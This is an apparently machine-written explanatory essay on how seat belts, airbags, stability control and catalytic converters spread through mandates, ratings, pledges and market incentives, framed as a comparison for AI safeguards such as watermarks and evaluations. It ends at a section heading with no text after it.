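# Mandates and market incentives in the spread of safety technology: what cars suggest about AI safeguards

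## How safety equipment spreads and who gains from it

Car safety technology is equipment that prevents crashes, protects people when crashes happen, or limits the harm cars do to others. Seat belts, catalytic converters, airbags and electronic stability control all went from rare to nearly universal on new cars between the 1950s and the 2010s. Each spread through a different mix of law, public money, customer demand and pressure from testers and insurers. Since 2023, a similar choice about how to spread safeguards has come up for artificial intelligence. The main safeguards at issue are watermarks, which are signals hidden in AI-generated text, images, sound or video that a detector can find, and evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, that bear on its safety. Which route suits each safeguard depends largely on who gains from it and who pays for it.

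### Four devices

A seat belt is a strap or pair of straps that holds an occupant in place during a crash so that the body does not strike the inside of the car. An airbag is a fabric cushion that rapidly inflates with gas when a sensor detects a hard impact. *The U.S. Air Bag Regulations* (Nishida, 1996) describes frontal airbags that deploy in impacts equivalent to hitting a barrier at about 12 miles per hour or more. These airbags do not deploy in side, rear or rollover crashes, and they deploy only once, so they supplement the belt rather than replace it.

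Electronic stability control acts before a crash, when its sensors and computer detect that the car is not going where the driver is steering. According to Transport Canada's *Electronic stability control*, the system then briefly brakes one or more wheels, reduces engine power, or does both, to bring the car back to the intended direction.

A catalytic converter sits in a car's exhaust pipe, where exhaust gas flows over a thin coating of metals such as platinum. The metals speed up the reactions that turn carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and (in later designs) nitrogen oxides into carbon dioxide, water and nitrogen. The converter makes the air cleaner but does not protect the car's occupants in a crash.

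Unlike the other three, the belt works only if somebody buckles it, so its fitment rate can differ from its use rate. The fitment rate is the share of new products sold that carry a given safeguard, and the use rate is the share of people who use a safeguard that is there. Nearly every new American car had belts after federal standards began requiring them in January 1968, yet Nishida puts the use rate at only about 15 percent at the start of the 1980s and about 60 percent by 1996. Some of the people who didn't buckle up underestimated the danger, and others may have disliked the belt more than they feared a crash. Nishida cites a 1987 calculation by Mannering and colleagues in which the time spent buckling up, over the years a person owns a car, cost $6,442 against a safety benefit of $5,249. That result depends heavily on the dollar value given to a few seconds, but it shows that a person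 can know the risk and still decline to buckle up.

### The routes

A mandate is a legal requirement that a product carry a device, meet a standard or undergo a test. A market incentive is anything that makes a safeguard profitable for a firm without requiring it. The simplest is consumer demand, when buyers are willing to pay extra for the device. A subsidy, such as a grant or a tax credit, lowers the price for buyers, and taxpayers cover the difference.

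Ratings influence demand indirectly, because shoppers compare the scores that independent testers publish, and makers add equipment to score well. Matt Moore of the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American research body that studies insurance claims, called ratings "an important marketing tool for carmakers" and credited them with faster rollouts (FenderBender, *Study: Mandates Impact Pace of Change for Car Safety*, 2019). Moore is not a neutral party, since the institute's sister organization, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), issues such ratings. Car insurers and their associations fund both bodies entirely (Moore, *ADAS and Automated Driving*, 2025). The spread of equipment through ratings therefore depends partly on insurers, who pay for the tests and save money when crashes become rarer or milder.

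Insurers can also directly encourage safety by charging less for a safer car or a safer driver. This works only where the insurer can observe the safeguard. An airbag is listed in the car's specification, but an insurer cannot easily tell who wears a belt, and Nishida gives this as the main obstacle to separate premiums for wearers and non-wearers. Some companies offered a discount to drivers who promised to buckle up. The effect of liability, the prospect of paying damages in court, is less predictable. It can push a maker to add a device if leaving it out would look negligent, but American car makers also feared that airbags would bring more lawsuits.

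A government can promote safety equipment by requiring it in the cars it buys. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to set safety standards for the cars it purchased. The first standards included requirements for the strength and quality of seat belts. This gave carmakers a reason to start producing equipment that met the standards, while private buyers remained free to choose.

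A voluntary pledge is a public promise by firms to adopt a safeguard, with no legal penalty for breaking it. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* reports that rear cameras spread faster after a mandate was announced, as did automatic front braking after a pledge. This is suggestive evidence at best that the announcements sped up adoption, because regulators and firms tend to commit to equipment that is already becoming common.

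### When buyers pay and when society gains

The private benefit of a safeguard is the gain to the person who buys the product. The external benefit is the gain to people other than the buyer and seller, such as pedestrians, other drivers, and anyone who breathes the air.

- A buyer pays for the device if the private benefit, as the buyer perceives it, exceeds the price.
- Society gains if the private benefit plus the external benefit exceeds the cost.

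One condition can hold without the other because buyers misjudge their own benefit, or because much of the benefit goes to somebody else. Two imaginary devices show why it matters which of these is the cause. All the figures are invented, and the price equals the cost of production.

| Per car | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Price and cost | $400 | $300 |
| Private benefit | $600 | $2 |
| Private benefit as buyers perceive it | $300 | $2 |
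| External benefit | $0 | $800 |
| Net gain to society | $200 | $502 |
| Buyer's shortfall | $100 | $298 |

Device A is worth more than its price to everyone who would own one, but nobody buys it because buyers see only half of its $600 benefit. If they saw more than two-thirds, the perceived benefit would exceed the $400 price and they would buy it. A good information campaign, a published crash score or a neighbor's story could each be enough. A subsidy of a little over $100 or a mandate would also work, but neither is strictly necessary.

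Device B is the better investment for society but a very bad one for its owner. Buyers already understand it fully, so with more information they would still lose $298 by buying it, and an honest rating would only confirm that it does little for them. A voluntary pledge is fragile here because any firm that breaks it can undercut the firms that keep it by nearly $300 a car. Unless buyers are unusually generous, the remaining options are a subsidy of at least $298 or a mandate. A mandate leaves the $298 loss with the buyer, while a subsidy shifts it to the taxpayer.

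Airbags are much like Device A. Nishida cites a 1979 survey in which 1,500 licensed drivers estimated their chance of being in any kind of car accident in the next year. The true average was about one in ten, but only 23 percent put their own risk that high, and the majority chose one in 100 or less. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, found that consumers became more willing to pay for airbags as they heard about real experience with them from the media and friends, and concluded that the market had generally worked efficiently. This is evidence for the information route, although federal rules already required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts. The catalytic converter is close to a pure Device B, because the owner breathes only a small fraction of the air it cleans.

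Most real devices benefit both their users and other people. Even a seat belt saves other people money, since they pay much of the hospital bill when a driver is hurt. In American data that Nishida reports, the average inpatient charge was $13,937 for unbelted drivers and $9,004 for belted ones, and private insurance and public programs covered 85 percent of the charges. Nishida estimates that non-wearers pass on $2.6 billion a year in medical costs, or about $10 for every American. The estimate assumes that wearers and non-wearers have equally severe crashes, so it is probably too high if reckless drivers are less likely to wear a belt.

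Safety equipment may also harm people outside the car. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who feel protected take more risks, which would shift some danger onto pedestrians. In 1984 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes American car safety rules, found no convincing data for the effect, and researchers had not settled the matter when Nishida wrote.

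The invented example also treats all buyers as alike, which makes the mandate look better than it is. NHTSA estimated in 1984 that a lap-and-shoulder belt saves 40 to 50 percent of the occupants who would otherwise die, an airbag alone 20 to 40 percent, and the two together 45 to 55 percent. An airbag therefore adds about five percentage points for someone who wears a belt and several times as much for someone who doesn't. Under a mandate both pay the same price, so belt wearers can end up worse off even when the average driver is better off.

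However, a mandate can lower the price of safety equipment by raising the volume produced. NHTSA put the price of a full set of front airbags, in 1982 dollars, at $1,500 a car if makers produced 10,000 sets a year, $600 at 100,000 sets and $320 at a million. It also estimated that 38 percent of consumers would pay $300 but only 8 percent would pay $600. An airbag sold as an expensive option would therefore stay expensive because few people would buy it. A mandate brings production to high volume at once, and no maker has to risk going first. Still, these figures do not quite prove that a mandate was needed. Americans bought roughly ten million new cars a year in the mid-1980s, and 8 percent of that is 800,000, far above the volume at which the price was $600. A firm willing to lose money for a while might have reached high volume without a mandate, if people had bought airbags at the rate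 they told the survey they would.

### What a rule can demand

Mandates vary in how much they leave to the manufacturer. A design standard names the device to install, while a performance standard sets a result and lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the basis of American car safety rules, calls for performance standards. The rule on protecting occupants therefore describes a test in which the car hits a barrier at 30 miles per hour and readings from the test dummies must stay within set injury limits for the head, chest and thigh.

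The advantage of a performance standard is that firms can look for the cheapest way to pass, but this becomes a weakness if the test misses something that matters. When the American rule required protection that needed no action by the occupant, carmakers could comply with airbags, which cost several hundred dollars, or with self-fastening belts, the simplest of which cost about $40 more than ordinary belts. About 27 million new cars got self-fastening belts between 1987 and 1994, and occupants who disliked the belts could unhook many of them. Congress ended the choice in 1991 with a law that required airbags, which in effect turned a performance standard into a design standard. A rule can also combine the two kinds of standard, as the American requirement for stability control does by describing the equipment and setting a steering test.

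A technology-forcing rule requires a result that no product on sale can yet achieve. It is usually a performance standard with a deadline. The classic example is the set of exhaust limits that Congress passed in 1970, which led carmakers to adopt the catalytic converter. Such a rule gives firms a reason to invent something for which they have no paying customers. It is also risky, because the regulator has to guess what engineers can do by the deadline, and the firms, who know more about that, have a strong incentive to say the target is impossible.

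### Why the road lags behind the showroom

Even a mandate with perfect compliance changes only new cars, and cars last a long time. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) counts 289 million light vehicles in use in the United States and just over 16 million new registrations in 2024, so new vehicles make up about 5.5 percent of the fleet each year. If every new vehicle carries a device, no older one does, and each new vehicle replaces one of the oldest, half the fleet has the device after about 9 years (50 ÷ 5.5) and nine-tenths after about 16.

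That is the fastest case. Owners also wreck and scrap fairly new cars, some of which already carry the device. If they scrapped cars with no regard to age at all, half the fleet would take about 12 years and nine-tenths about 40. The truth lies somewhere between, and nothing suggests that it is about to improve. Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) expects sales of 16.1 million in 2026, and a Toyota executive whom Kirchner (2026) quotes in *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity* put the average age of American vehicles at a record 13 years. (An AI developer, by contrast, can change a hosted model for all its users in a day.)

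The spread of stability control is consistent with this arithmetic. The United States has required it on new light vehicles since September 2011, and many models had it well before then. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), it was standard or optional on 80 percent of registered vehicles in 2023 and will reach 95 percent in 2034. In 2012, researchers expected it to reach 95 percent by 2029, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Advances in auto safety technology take 30 years to spread* (2012). Longer-lived cars and the 2020 sales slump probably explain most of the delay.

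These figures count every vehicle whose model offered the device, even if the first buyer declined it, so they can be much higher than the share of vehicles that have it. Cruise control that also keeps the car centered in its lane was available on 12 percent of registered vehicles in 2023, but the Highway Loss Data Institute estimates that only 5 percent had it.

A mandate still speeds adoption considerably. IIHS calculated in 2012 that forward collision warning, which alerts a driver who is closing too fast on the car ahead, would be available on 95 percent of vehicles in 2049 if it spread without a mandate. Canadian Underwriter reported that if every new car had the system from 2013, the date would be 2034, which is 15 years sooner but still 21 years after the system became standard on new cars.

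## Seat belts: from option to requirement to habit, 1949 to today

In 1949 the American carmaker Nash installed seat belts in 40,000 cars. When it checked a year later, people had used only 1,000 of them, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history commissioned by the US transport department. Time magazine later wrote that customers had torn the belts out or cut them off with razor blades. Carmakers cited the episode for years as proof that safety does not sell.

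Nash was a poor test, though, because nobody had yet seriously tried to explain to buyers why they might want a belt. Many people thought that being thrown from a crashing car was safer than staying in it. In 1954, researchers at Cornell University used detailed police and doctors' reports on crashes in three states to show that ejection more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Doctors' associations then urged carmakers to install belts, and at least one insurer cut premiums by 10 percent for cars with two or more belts.

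### Ford's 1956 campaign

Ford ran a much better test with its 1956 models, which went on sale in September 1955. Its engineers had compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 closely matched cars without them and found about 60 percent less injury with belts. The new models came standard with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly on impact, and buyers could order belts and interior padding as options. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to $21.8 million and set aside a third of that to promote safety. In one live television demonstration, a crane lifted a car by a seat belt.

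The belts were not especially cheap. The Henry Ford museum's entry on the sales brochure, *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, lists them as a $9 option, while Ronan gives about $30 for a front pair with installation. Both figures can be right if $9 bought one belt, because two belts would then cost $18 and Ronan puts the charge for installing a pair at $12.

Popular accounts often say that about 2 percent of Ford's buyers took the belts. Ronan quotes a Ford press release of November 1956 that puts the share at one in seven. He also gives a figure of 11.2 percent of the 1956 models and doesn't reconcile the two. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress that demand had far exceeded expectations. Suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month faced orders for 1,000 a day. If those orders lasted all year and each car got two belts, they would have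 covered about 180,000 cars, or 12 percent of the 1.47 million that the division sold. Two percent would have been fewer than 30,000 cars, so the popular figure looks much too low. It may come from misremembering the Nash figure of 1,000 out of 40,000, or 2.5 percent, but that is a guess. The evidence for the higher figures comes mostly from Ford, which had a reason to present its options as popular.

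Seat belts sold well for a new option. According to Ford's press release, only 4 percent of buyers ordered power steering in its first year and 6 percent ordered tinted glass. Still, roughly six in seven buyers declined belts during the biggest safety campaign a carmaker had ever run, and Ronan estimates that only 5 to 7 percent of buyers across the industry ordered them.

The market shares give no sign that the campaign drove buyers away from Ford's cars. Ford's share of the American market rose slightly, from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while General Motors (GM) stayed at 50.8 percent, even though GM had restyled its Chevrolets that year and Ford had barely changed its cars. Some Ford officials believed that the safety message had sold 200,000 more cars than expected, but that is hard to check.

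Ford dropped the theme anyway. Chevrolet pulled ahead in late December 1955, and in late January Ford's top managers told the public relations department to play down safety and promote styling and performance. By late summer the advertisements did not mention safety. Ford executives gave declining sales as the reason. Ronan also relays an explanation from Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate whose 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the design of American cars. Nader wrote that a GM executive called Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object to the campaign, and that GM also appealed to Ford executives who had worked for GM. Nader is Ronan's only source for these approaches, so they are plausible but not well established.

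GM's hostility to belts is much better documented. It refused to help pay for the Cornell research, which Ford and Chrysler supported. Its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired an industry committee in 1955 that called belts "not essential for safe driving" and said recommending them would be unethical. Gandelot cited medical research in which scientists strapped drugged dogs into a cage with window-washers' belts and dropped the cage. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the industry never published it.

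GM had said that it would not offer belts, but competition from Ford, which was advertising them everywhere, led it to offer them as an option by late fall 1955. But when the testing organization Consumers Union examined 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards, including belts offered on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Buyers could not tell a strong belt from a weak one by looking.

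Ronan blames Ford's retreat for a ten-year delay and, using Ford's own estimates, for 200,000 unnecessary deaths. That number is far too high. It depends on belts halving the 40,000 annual road deaths, which would have required almost every car to have them and almost every occupant to buckle up. Later experience showed that getting people to buckle up takes a long time.

### Volvo's patent

In Sweden, a customer pushed for seat belts. Vattenfall, the state power company, had about 1,500 vehicles, and its staff's travel accidents rose sharply between 1953 and 1954. According to Vattenfall's own history, it asked carmakers for belts, but they showed little interest, thinking belts would frighten motorists. Two Vattenfall engineers therefore designed a belt that ran diagonally across the chest. Vattenfall began installing the belt in its own vehicles in 1956, and Volvo made it standard on certain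 models in 1958.

Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin then designed the three-point belt that nearly every car now has. One strap crosses the chest and another the hips, and the two meet beside the hip, so the wearer can fasten both with one hand. Volvo introduced the belt in 1959. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an article by the German patent office (DPMA), reports that more than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had belts of some kind by 1961.

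Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* says that the company gave the patent "for free to the world." This is right in substance, but Volvo did seek control of the design. It applied for patents in several countries, and the US Patent Office granted it one in July 1962. Volvo gave up the chance to charge its rivals or shut them out. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a profile from an MIT program on inventors, agrees that Volvo let all carmakers use the design for free. Some accounts say that Volvo did so immediately, while the MIT profile mentions the decision alongside events of 1963.

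Volvo's free patent removed one cost for its rivals but gave them no reason to use the design. *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety* (Waters, Macnabb and Brown, 1998) describes how American carmakers of the late 1960s installed separate lap and shoulder belts, each with its own buckle. The shoulder belts did not adjust themselves, so some drivers could not reach the dashboard controls. Thousands of imported cars sold in the United States already had better European belts.

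### From option to requirement

American demand for seat belts grew quickly in the early 1960s. Time reported in 1963 that annual sales had tripled since 1960 to $63 million and were running at twice the 1962 rate. Every carmaker offered belts, at prices from $16.80 on a Ford to $21.50 on a Cadillac, and one chain of gas stations had done well selling and installing them for $5.95. Studebaker had just made them standard. The number of belt makers had grown from eight to about 84, and one newcomer sold a belt that snapped in a collision at 15 miles per hour. In response, 32 leading firms joined a council that certified belts able to withstand a sudden load of 4,000 pounds.

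States were already starting to require seat belts. A 1961 Wisconsin law required front belts in new cars from 1962, according to Digital Trends' *The history and possible future of the seatbelt*. When Time published its report, six states and the District of Columbia had passed belt laws, and 30 more states were considering them. Once enough states require belts, a carmaker that sells nationally has a reason to install them in every car, and the industry expected belts to be standard everywhere by 1965.

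Government agencies also put belts in their own vehicles. The US Forest Service installed them in cars and some trucks as early as 1954, and in 1955 a medical board advising the armed forces recommended them for all military vehicles. The 1964 law on safety standards for federal purchases extended the idea to the government's ordinary cars, over the carmakers' opposition.

Waters and colleagues estimate that 9 percent of American cars had belts in 1963 and about 30 percent in 1966. (Time's figures imply 12 percent for 1963.) New cars replace only a small part of the fleet each year, so this rise suggests that most new cars already had belts by 1966, or that many owners had added them. Either way, the federal mandate completed a change that buyers, states and government purchasers had begun.

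The mandate came out of public alarm about road deaths, which had reached about 50,000 a year, and Nader's argument that car design caused many of the injuries. Congress responded with the 1966 safety act, whose first standards required belts in new cars from January 1968. Carmakers had warned that belts would spoil the styling, raise prices and reduce sales. They put the cost of the new belts at $23 to $34, while two senators who investigated put it at about $3. Sales did not fall, and some carmakers began to advertise their new safety features.

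The carmakers' other prediction, that Americans would not wear the belts, was correct. Waters and colleagues argue that the carmakers helped make it come true. Executives publicly called the belts ugly (one compared them to spaghetti) and dwelt on the minor injuries that shoulder straps could cause. It is hard to know how much this affected belt use. Canadians drove mostly the same cars and at first wore belts about as rarely, but belt use in Canada later followed a very different course.

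### Belts without wearers

Before the mandate, people who had belts had usually chosen them. A National Safety Council survey in the mid-1960s found that 44 percent of people who had bought optional belts wore them all the time, and 67 percent wore them on longer trips. If 30 percent of cars had belts and 44 percent of their owners always wore them, about 13 percent of drivers wore belts regularly in 1966. By the early 1980s nearly every car had belts, yet Roos (2020), in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire*, puts regular use at 14 percent of Americans. The comparison is rough, partly because people tend to exaggerate their belt use in surveys. But even if the true figure for 1966 was half as high, tens of millions of people had belts because of the mandate and didn't regularly wear them.

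Regulators first tried to solve the problem with more equipment. Cars from the 1971 model year had a buzzer that sounded when an occupant was unbelted. The buzzer did little, so NHTSA required an ignition interlock on 1974 models, which prevented the car from starting until the driver buckled up. The interlock was a cheap technical way to get people to use the belts already in their cars, but it was a political disaster. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar whom Roos quotes, says that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about President Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre," the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. In 1974 Congress abolished the requirement and limited the buzzer to eight seconds.

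The interlock annoyed every unbelted driver on every trip, even one moving the car a few feet, and drivers could not avoid it by risking a small fine. It also made drivers feel the government's presence inside the car more than the belt alone had. Canada never required the device. Like Australia and many other countries, it instead passed laws requiring people to wear belts. By the late 1990s, belt use in Australia, Canada and Western Europe was near or above 90 percent, compared with about 60 percent in the United States.

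### Laws on wearing belts

New York's law, which took effect in December 1984, was the first state law to require adults to wear seat belts. Other states followed quickly, partly because a 1984 federal rule gave carmakers a strong reason to lobby for such laws. Opponents saw the laws as an attack on personal freedom. David Hollister, who introduced a belt bill in Michigan, received hate mail comparing him to Hitler. Four states passed laws, repealed them and then passed them again.

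The best early evidence on these laws is in Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). They assembled belt-use data for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, mainly from observers who stood at intersections and counted belted drivers and front passengers. On average, use rose from 31 percent before a state's law to 48 percent right after it, but the states differed greatly.

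| State | Could police stop a driver just for being unbelted? | Before the law | Just after | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Yes | 16% | 52% | 75% |
| Hawaii | Yes | 33% | 73% | 81% |
| California | Only from 1993 | 26% | 45% | 89% |
| Idaho | No | 24% | 27% | 57% |
| South Dakota | No | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| New Hampshire | No law for adults | n/a | n/a | 56% |

Much of the variation comes from enforcement. A primary law lets police stop a driver for not wearing a belt, while a secondary law lets them issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else. Cohen and Einav estimate that a secondary law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and a primary law by about 22, after allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. When California switched from secondary to primary enforcement in 1993, use rose from 67 to 81 percent.

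Germany required belts in new cars from 1974 and required people to wear them from 1976, but at first set no fine. The requirement alone had some effect, but adding a small fine increased use greatly. Use stood at about 60 percent until August 1984, when Germany introduced a fine of 40 marks, and then rose to over 90 percent, according to DPMA.

Laws do not fully explain the rise in seat belt use. New Hampshire has never required adults to wear belts, yet 56 percent of its front-seat occupants wore them in 1998, about four times the national rate in the early 1980s. People there saw the same national campaigns as everyone else and often drove in neighboring states that had belt laws. Buckling up had also become normal, and children who grew up doing it kept doing it as adults. Laws elsewhere probably helped create that habit, so New Hampshire's rate is only a rough guide to how many people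 would have worn belts if no state had required them.

National seat belt use rose for decades. It was 58 percent in the first national observation survey, in 1994 (Polson, Werth and Enriquez, *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*), and 79 percent in 2003. In 1997 the federal government set a target of 90 percent by 2005, but the country didn't reach it until 2016. *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (NHTSA, 2026) puts the rate at 91.3 percent, with a margin of error of about two points. The rate has hardly changed since 2016, even though 35 states now have primary laws. The gap between those states and the rest has narrowed to about three points, 91.9 against 88.7 percent, as one would expect if most people now buckle up without thinking about the police.

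People who still don't wear seat belts differ from typical drivers. About 9 percent of front-seat occupants were unbelted in 2024, but they made up almost 40 percent of those killed in daytime crashes. NHTSA now estimates that belts reduce the risk of death in front seats by 45 percent. If that were the only difference between the two groups, the unbelted would have been only about 15 percent of the dead. Most of their excess share of deaths must therefore come from having more crashes, or worse ones. The last few percentage points of belt use should therefore save more lives per point than earlier gains did, but they are also the hardest to achieve.

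### Do protected drivers take more risks?

All of this assumes that people drive the same way with a belt as without one. Protected drivers may take more risks, which is known as offsetting behavior. If those risks canceled the whole benefit, a safety mandate would save no lives.

Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that something close to this had happened after the American standards of the 1960s, which required padded dashboards, stronger windshields, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns as well as belts. Peltzman used the past relationship between death rates and economic and other conditions to estimate what the death rate would have been without the standards. The actual rate was about the same, and fewer deaths inside cars seemed to go with more deaths outside them. The result Peltzman stated most confidently was that regulation "has not affected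 the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023).

The method depends heavily on the estimate of what would have happened without the safety laws. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, published with a reply, reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to support predictions. It also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found that the laws had reduced deaths substantially, with little or no sign of offsetting behavior.

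Peltzman might also have found so little benefit from belts simply because few people wore them. If one occupant in seven buckles up and a belt prevents nearly half of deaths, belts in every car would cut occupant deaths by only 6 or 7 percent, and by less while many older cars had none. Low belt use cannot explain the whole result, because the padded dashboards and steering columns worked without the driver doing anything. But with so few belted drivers, the early years of the mandate were a bad time to look for changes in their behavior.

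The state belt-use laws provided a better test because they changed what people did in cars that already had belts. Cohen and Einav looked at deaths among car occupants separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Belts protect only occupants, so if wearing them makes drivers more reckless, deaths outside cars should rise when belt use rises.

Cohen and Einav estimated that each extra percentage point of seat belt use saved about 136 lives a year, and they found no statistically significant effect on deaths outside cars. They compared each state with itself over time and used only the part of the change in belt use that the new laws could explain. The timing of a law depended largely on politics and crowded legislative calendars, so it was unlikely to be a response to a sudden change in road deaths. A simple comparison of states shows more occupant deaths where more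 people wore belts, probably because people buckle up more where the roads are more dangerous.

They estimate that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the government expected. The gap could exist because drivers take somewhat more risks when belted, or because the first people to obey a new law are cautious ones who were already less likely to crash.

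Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved to primary enforcement. They found that primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent. Secondary laws had a smaller effect, which varied with the statistical method. Their main estimates again show no increase in deaths among people outside cars. But when they gave more weight to states with larger populations, three of four estimates linked a switch to primary enforcement with more such deaths. A modest offset therefore remains possible, but a complete one is very hard to reconcile with the fall in occupant deaths.

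The main evidence on the other side concerns airbags and antilock brakes rather than seat belts. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) argued that state averages don't show which drivers get the safety device. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State about their cars between 1992 and 1996, when both features were spreading, and matched the answers to official accident records. During those years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. The researchers modeled the choice of equipment and the chance of an accident together, because safety-conscious people were more likely to buy the equipment and might have had fewer accidents anyway.

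Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips, although they did not observe how anyone drove. The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. Only 16 accidents in the original sample caused an evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that airbags reduced the chance of such an accident by about 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percent, so the plausible effects range from a reduction of roughly 70 percent to an increase of roughly 30 percent. Drivers could have offset all of the safety benefit or none of it within that range, as Winston and colleagues partly acknowledge in a footnote.

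They do cite a more direct observation, that taxi drivers left shorter gaps to the car ahead when their cars had antilock brakes. Offsetting is more plausible with brakes than with belts, because a driver can feel the improved braking every day but notices no effect from a belt until something goes wrong.

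## Catalytic converters: an American requirement and European tax breaks, 1953 to 1993

In February 1953 Kenneth Hahn, an elected supervisor of Los Angeles County, began writing to the presidents of the big American carmakers about smog. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit had recently traced smog to a reaction in sunlight between unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides. Much of both came from cars. According to Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a timeline of early emissions law, a General Motors manager replied that only Los Angeles had this complaint, so something other than exhaust might be to blame.

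The industry's doubts faded within two years. A committee of carmakers' engineers visited Los Angeles in January 1954, and two Chrysler engineers later wrote that the trip had quickly made most members "believers." In 1955 a research institute working for the oil industry, which had attacked Haagen-Smit's theory, conceded that car exhaust was the largest single source of hydrocarbon pollution in the city's air.

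Knowing that cars caused the pollution gave no driver a reason to pay for a device to reduce it. Los Angeles County had about 3.8 million motor vehicles by 1969. A device that removed 90 percent of one car's pollution would have cut the county's total vehicle pollution by about one part in four million, and the car's owner would still have breathed everyone else's exhaust. In 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote that individuals would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars and that government therefore had to shape the market, as Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*.

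### A pact and a pledge

In 1955 the members of the Automobile Manufacturers Association agreed to share patents on emission controls free of royalties. This had a public benefit, since any member could use another's invention. But the members also came to an understanding about timing. In January 1958, just after Ford had annoyed its rivals by advertising its work on a catalyst, the association's engineering committee endorsed "a single announcement and uniform adoption date" for any smog device, so that no company could gain a publicity advantage.

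Carmakers feared competition over pollution controls, even though private buyers would not pay for them, because local governments and regulators wanted cleaner cars. In early 1964 Chrysler supplied Los Angeles County with cars that had its Cleaner Air Package, a set of engine adjustments that burned fuel more completely. County officials then said they would not buy Chryslers without the package for their 4,000-vehicle fleet. Ford's president complained that "Chrysler is playing us as suckers," and Ford soon offered the county cleaner cars of its own. Regulators could also infer from one company's working device that the others could probably make one too.

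The carmakers made one early pledge, in late 1959, to fit new cars in California with crankcase ventilation, a system costing about $10 that sends fumes leaking past the pistons back into the engine to burn. They announced it days before a hearing at which the state would present its exhaust limits. In an internal memo, the research director of American Motors wrote that the timing might "possibly slow down any regulatory action on this matter."

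The carmakers kept the promise in California, and in 1961 they extended it to the whole country after a member of President Kennedy's cabinet threatened them with a law. But during the 1964 model year Ford quietly dropped the system from most of its cars, except in states that required it, and did not restore it to all models until March 1965. Ford may have dropped it because clogged valves had caused maintenance trouble. Few customers are likely to have objected, since the fumes had never bothered them. The system cost only $10 a car, yet one of the largest carmakers kept its pledge to provide this external benefit for only a year or two.

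### California's two-device rule

In 1960 California passed a law requiring certified exhaust devices on most new cars sold in the state, starting one year after a new state board had tested and approved two. This timing meant the legislature did not have to guess when the technology would be ready, and waiting for two devices presumably kept a single supplier from getting a monopoly. The devices had to cut hydrocarbons by about 80 percent and carbon monoxide by about 60 percent compared with an average car without controls.

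Under this trigger, carmakers could postpone the requirement by not submitting any devices, as long as no one else was inventing them. In January 1964 the association's engineering committee resolved that members should aim to meet the requirement with their 1967 models and no sooner. An internal memo that March used the phrase "holding the line" and suggested that if the board approved two catalytic converters, the companies would probably have to say they lacked the engineering time to fit them to 1966 models.

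On June 17, 1964, the board approved four devices, all from companies outside the car industry. Three were catalytic converters and the fourth was an afterburner, which burns leftover fuel in the exhaust. The approvals made devices compulsory for 1966 models, bringing the date forward by a year. In August the four largest carmakers announced that they would equip most of their 1966 California cars after all, using their own systems. Chrysler had submitted its package for certification the previous October, so at least one company had a device nearly ready while the association was planning to wait.

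The developers of the four devices earned nothing from them, because the carmakers used their own engine adjustments and air pumps instead. Many independent developers then left the field, saying that California's process was too unreliable to justify the investment, according to an article from the Air & Waste Management Association (2009). California's health department observed in 1967 that rejecting the outsiders' technology had also relieved the carmakers of much of the pressure to keep improving. The trigger could keep working only if outside inventors expected to sell their devices, and after 1964 they had little reason to expect that.

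The devices that reached the road were disappointing. When the board tested 532 cars from the 1966 model year, more than half exceeded at least one emissions limit, and cars with more miles did worse. The carmakers blamed poor maintenance. The controls also raised emissions of nitrogen oxides, which the rules did not yet cover, by about 10 percent. Hahn complained that drivers had paid $47 million for "potential junk." The board replied that the average car came close to the standard.

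### The federal suit of 1969

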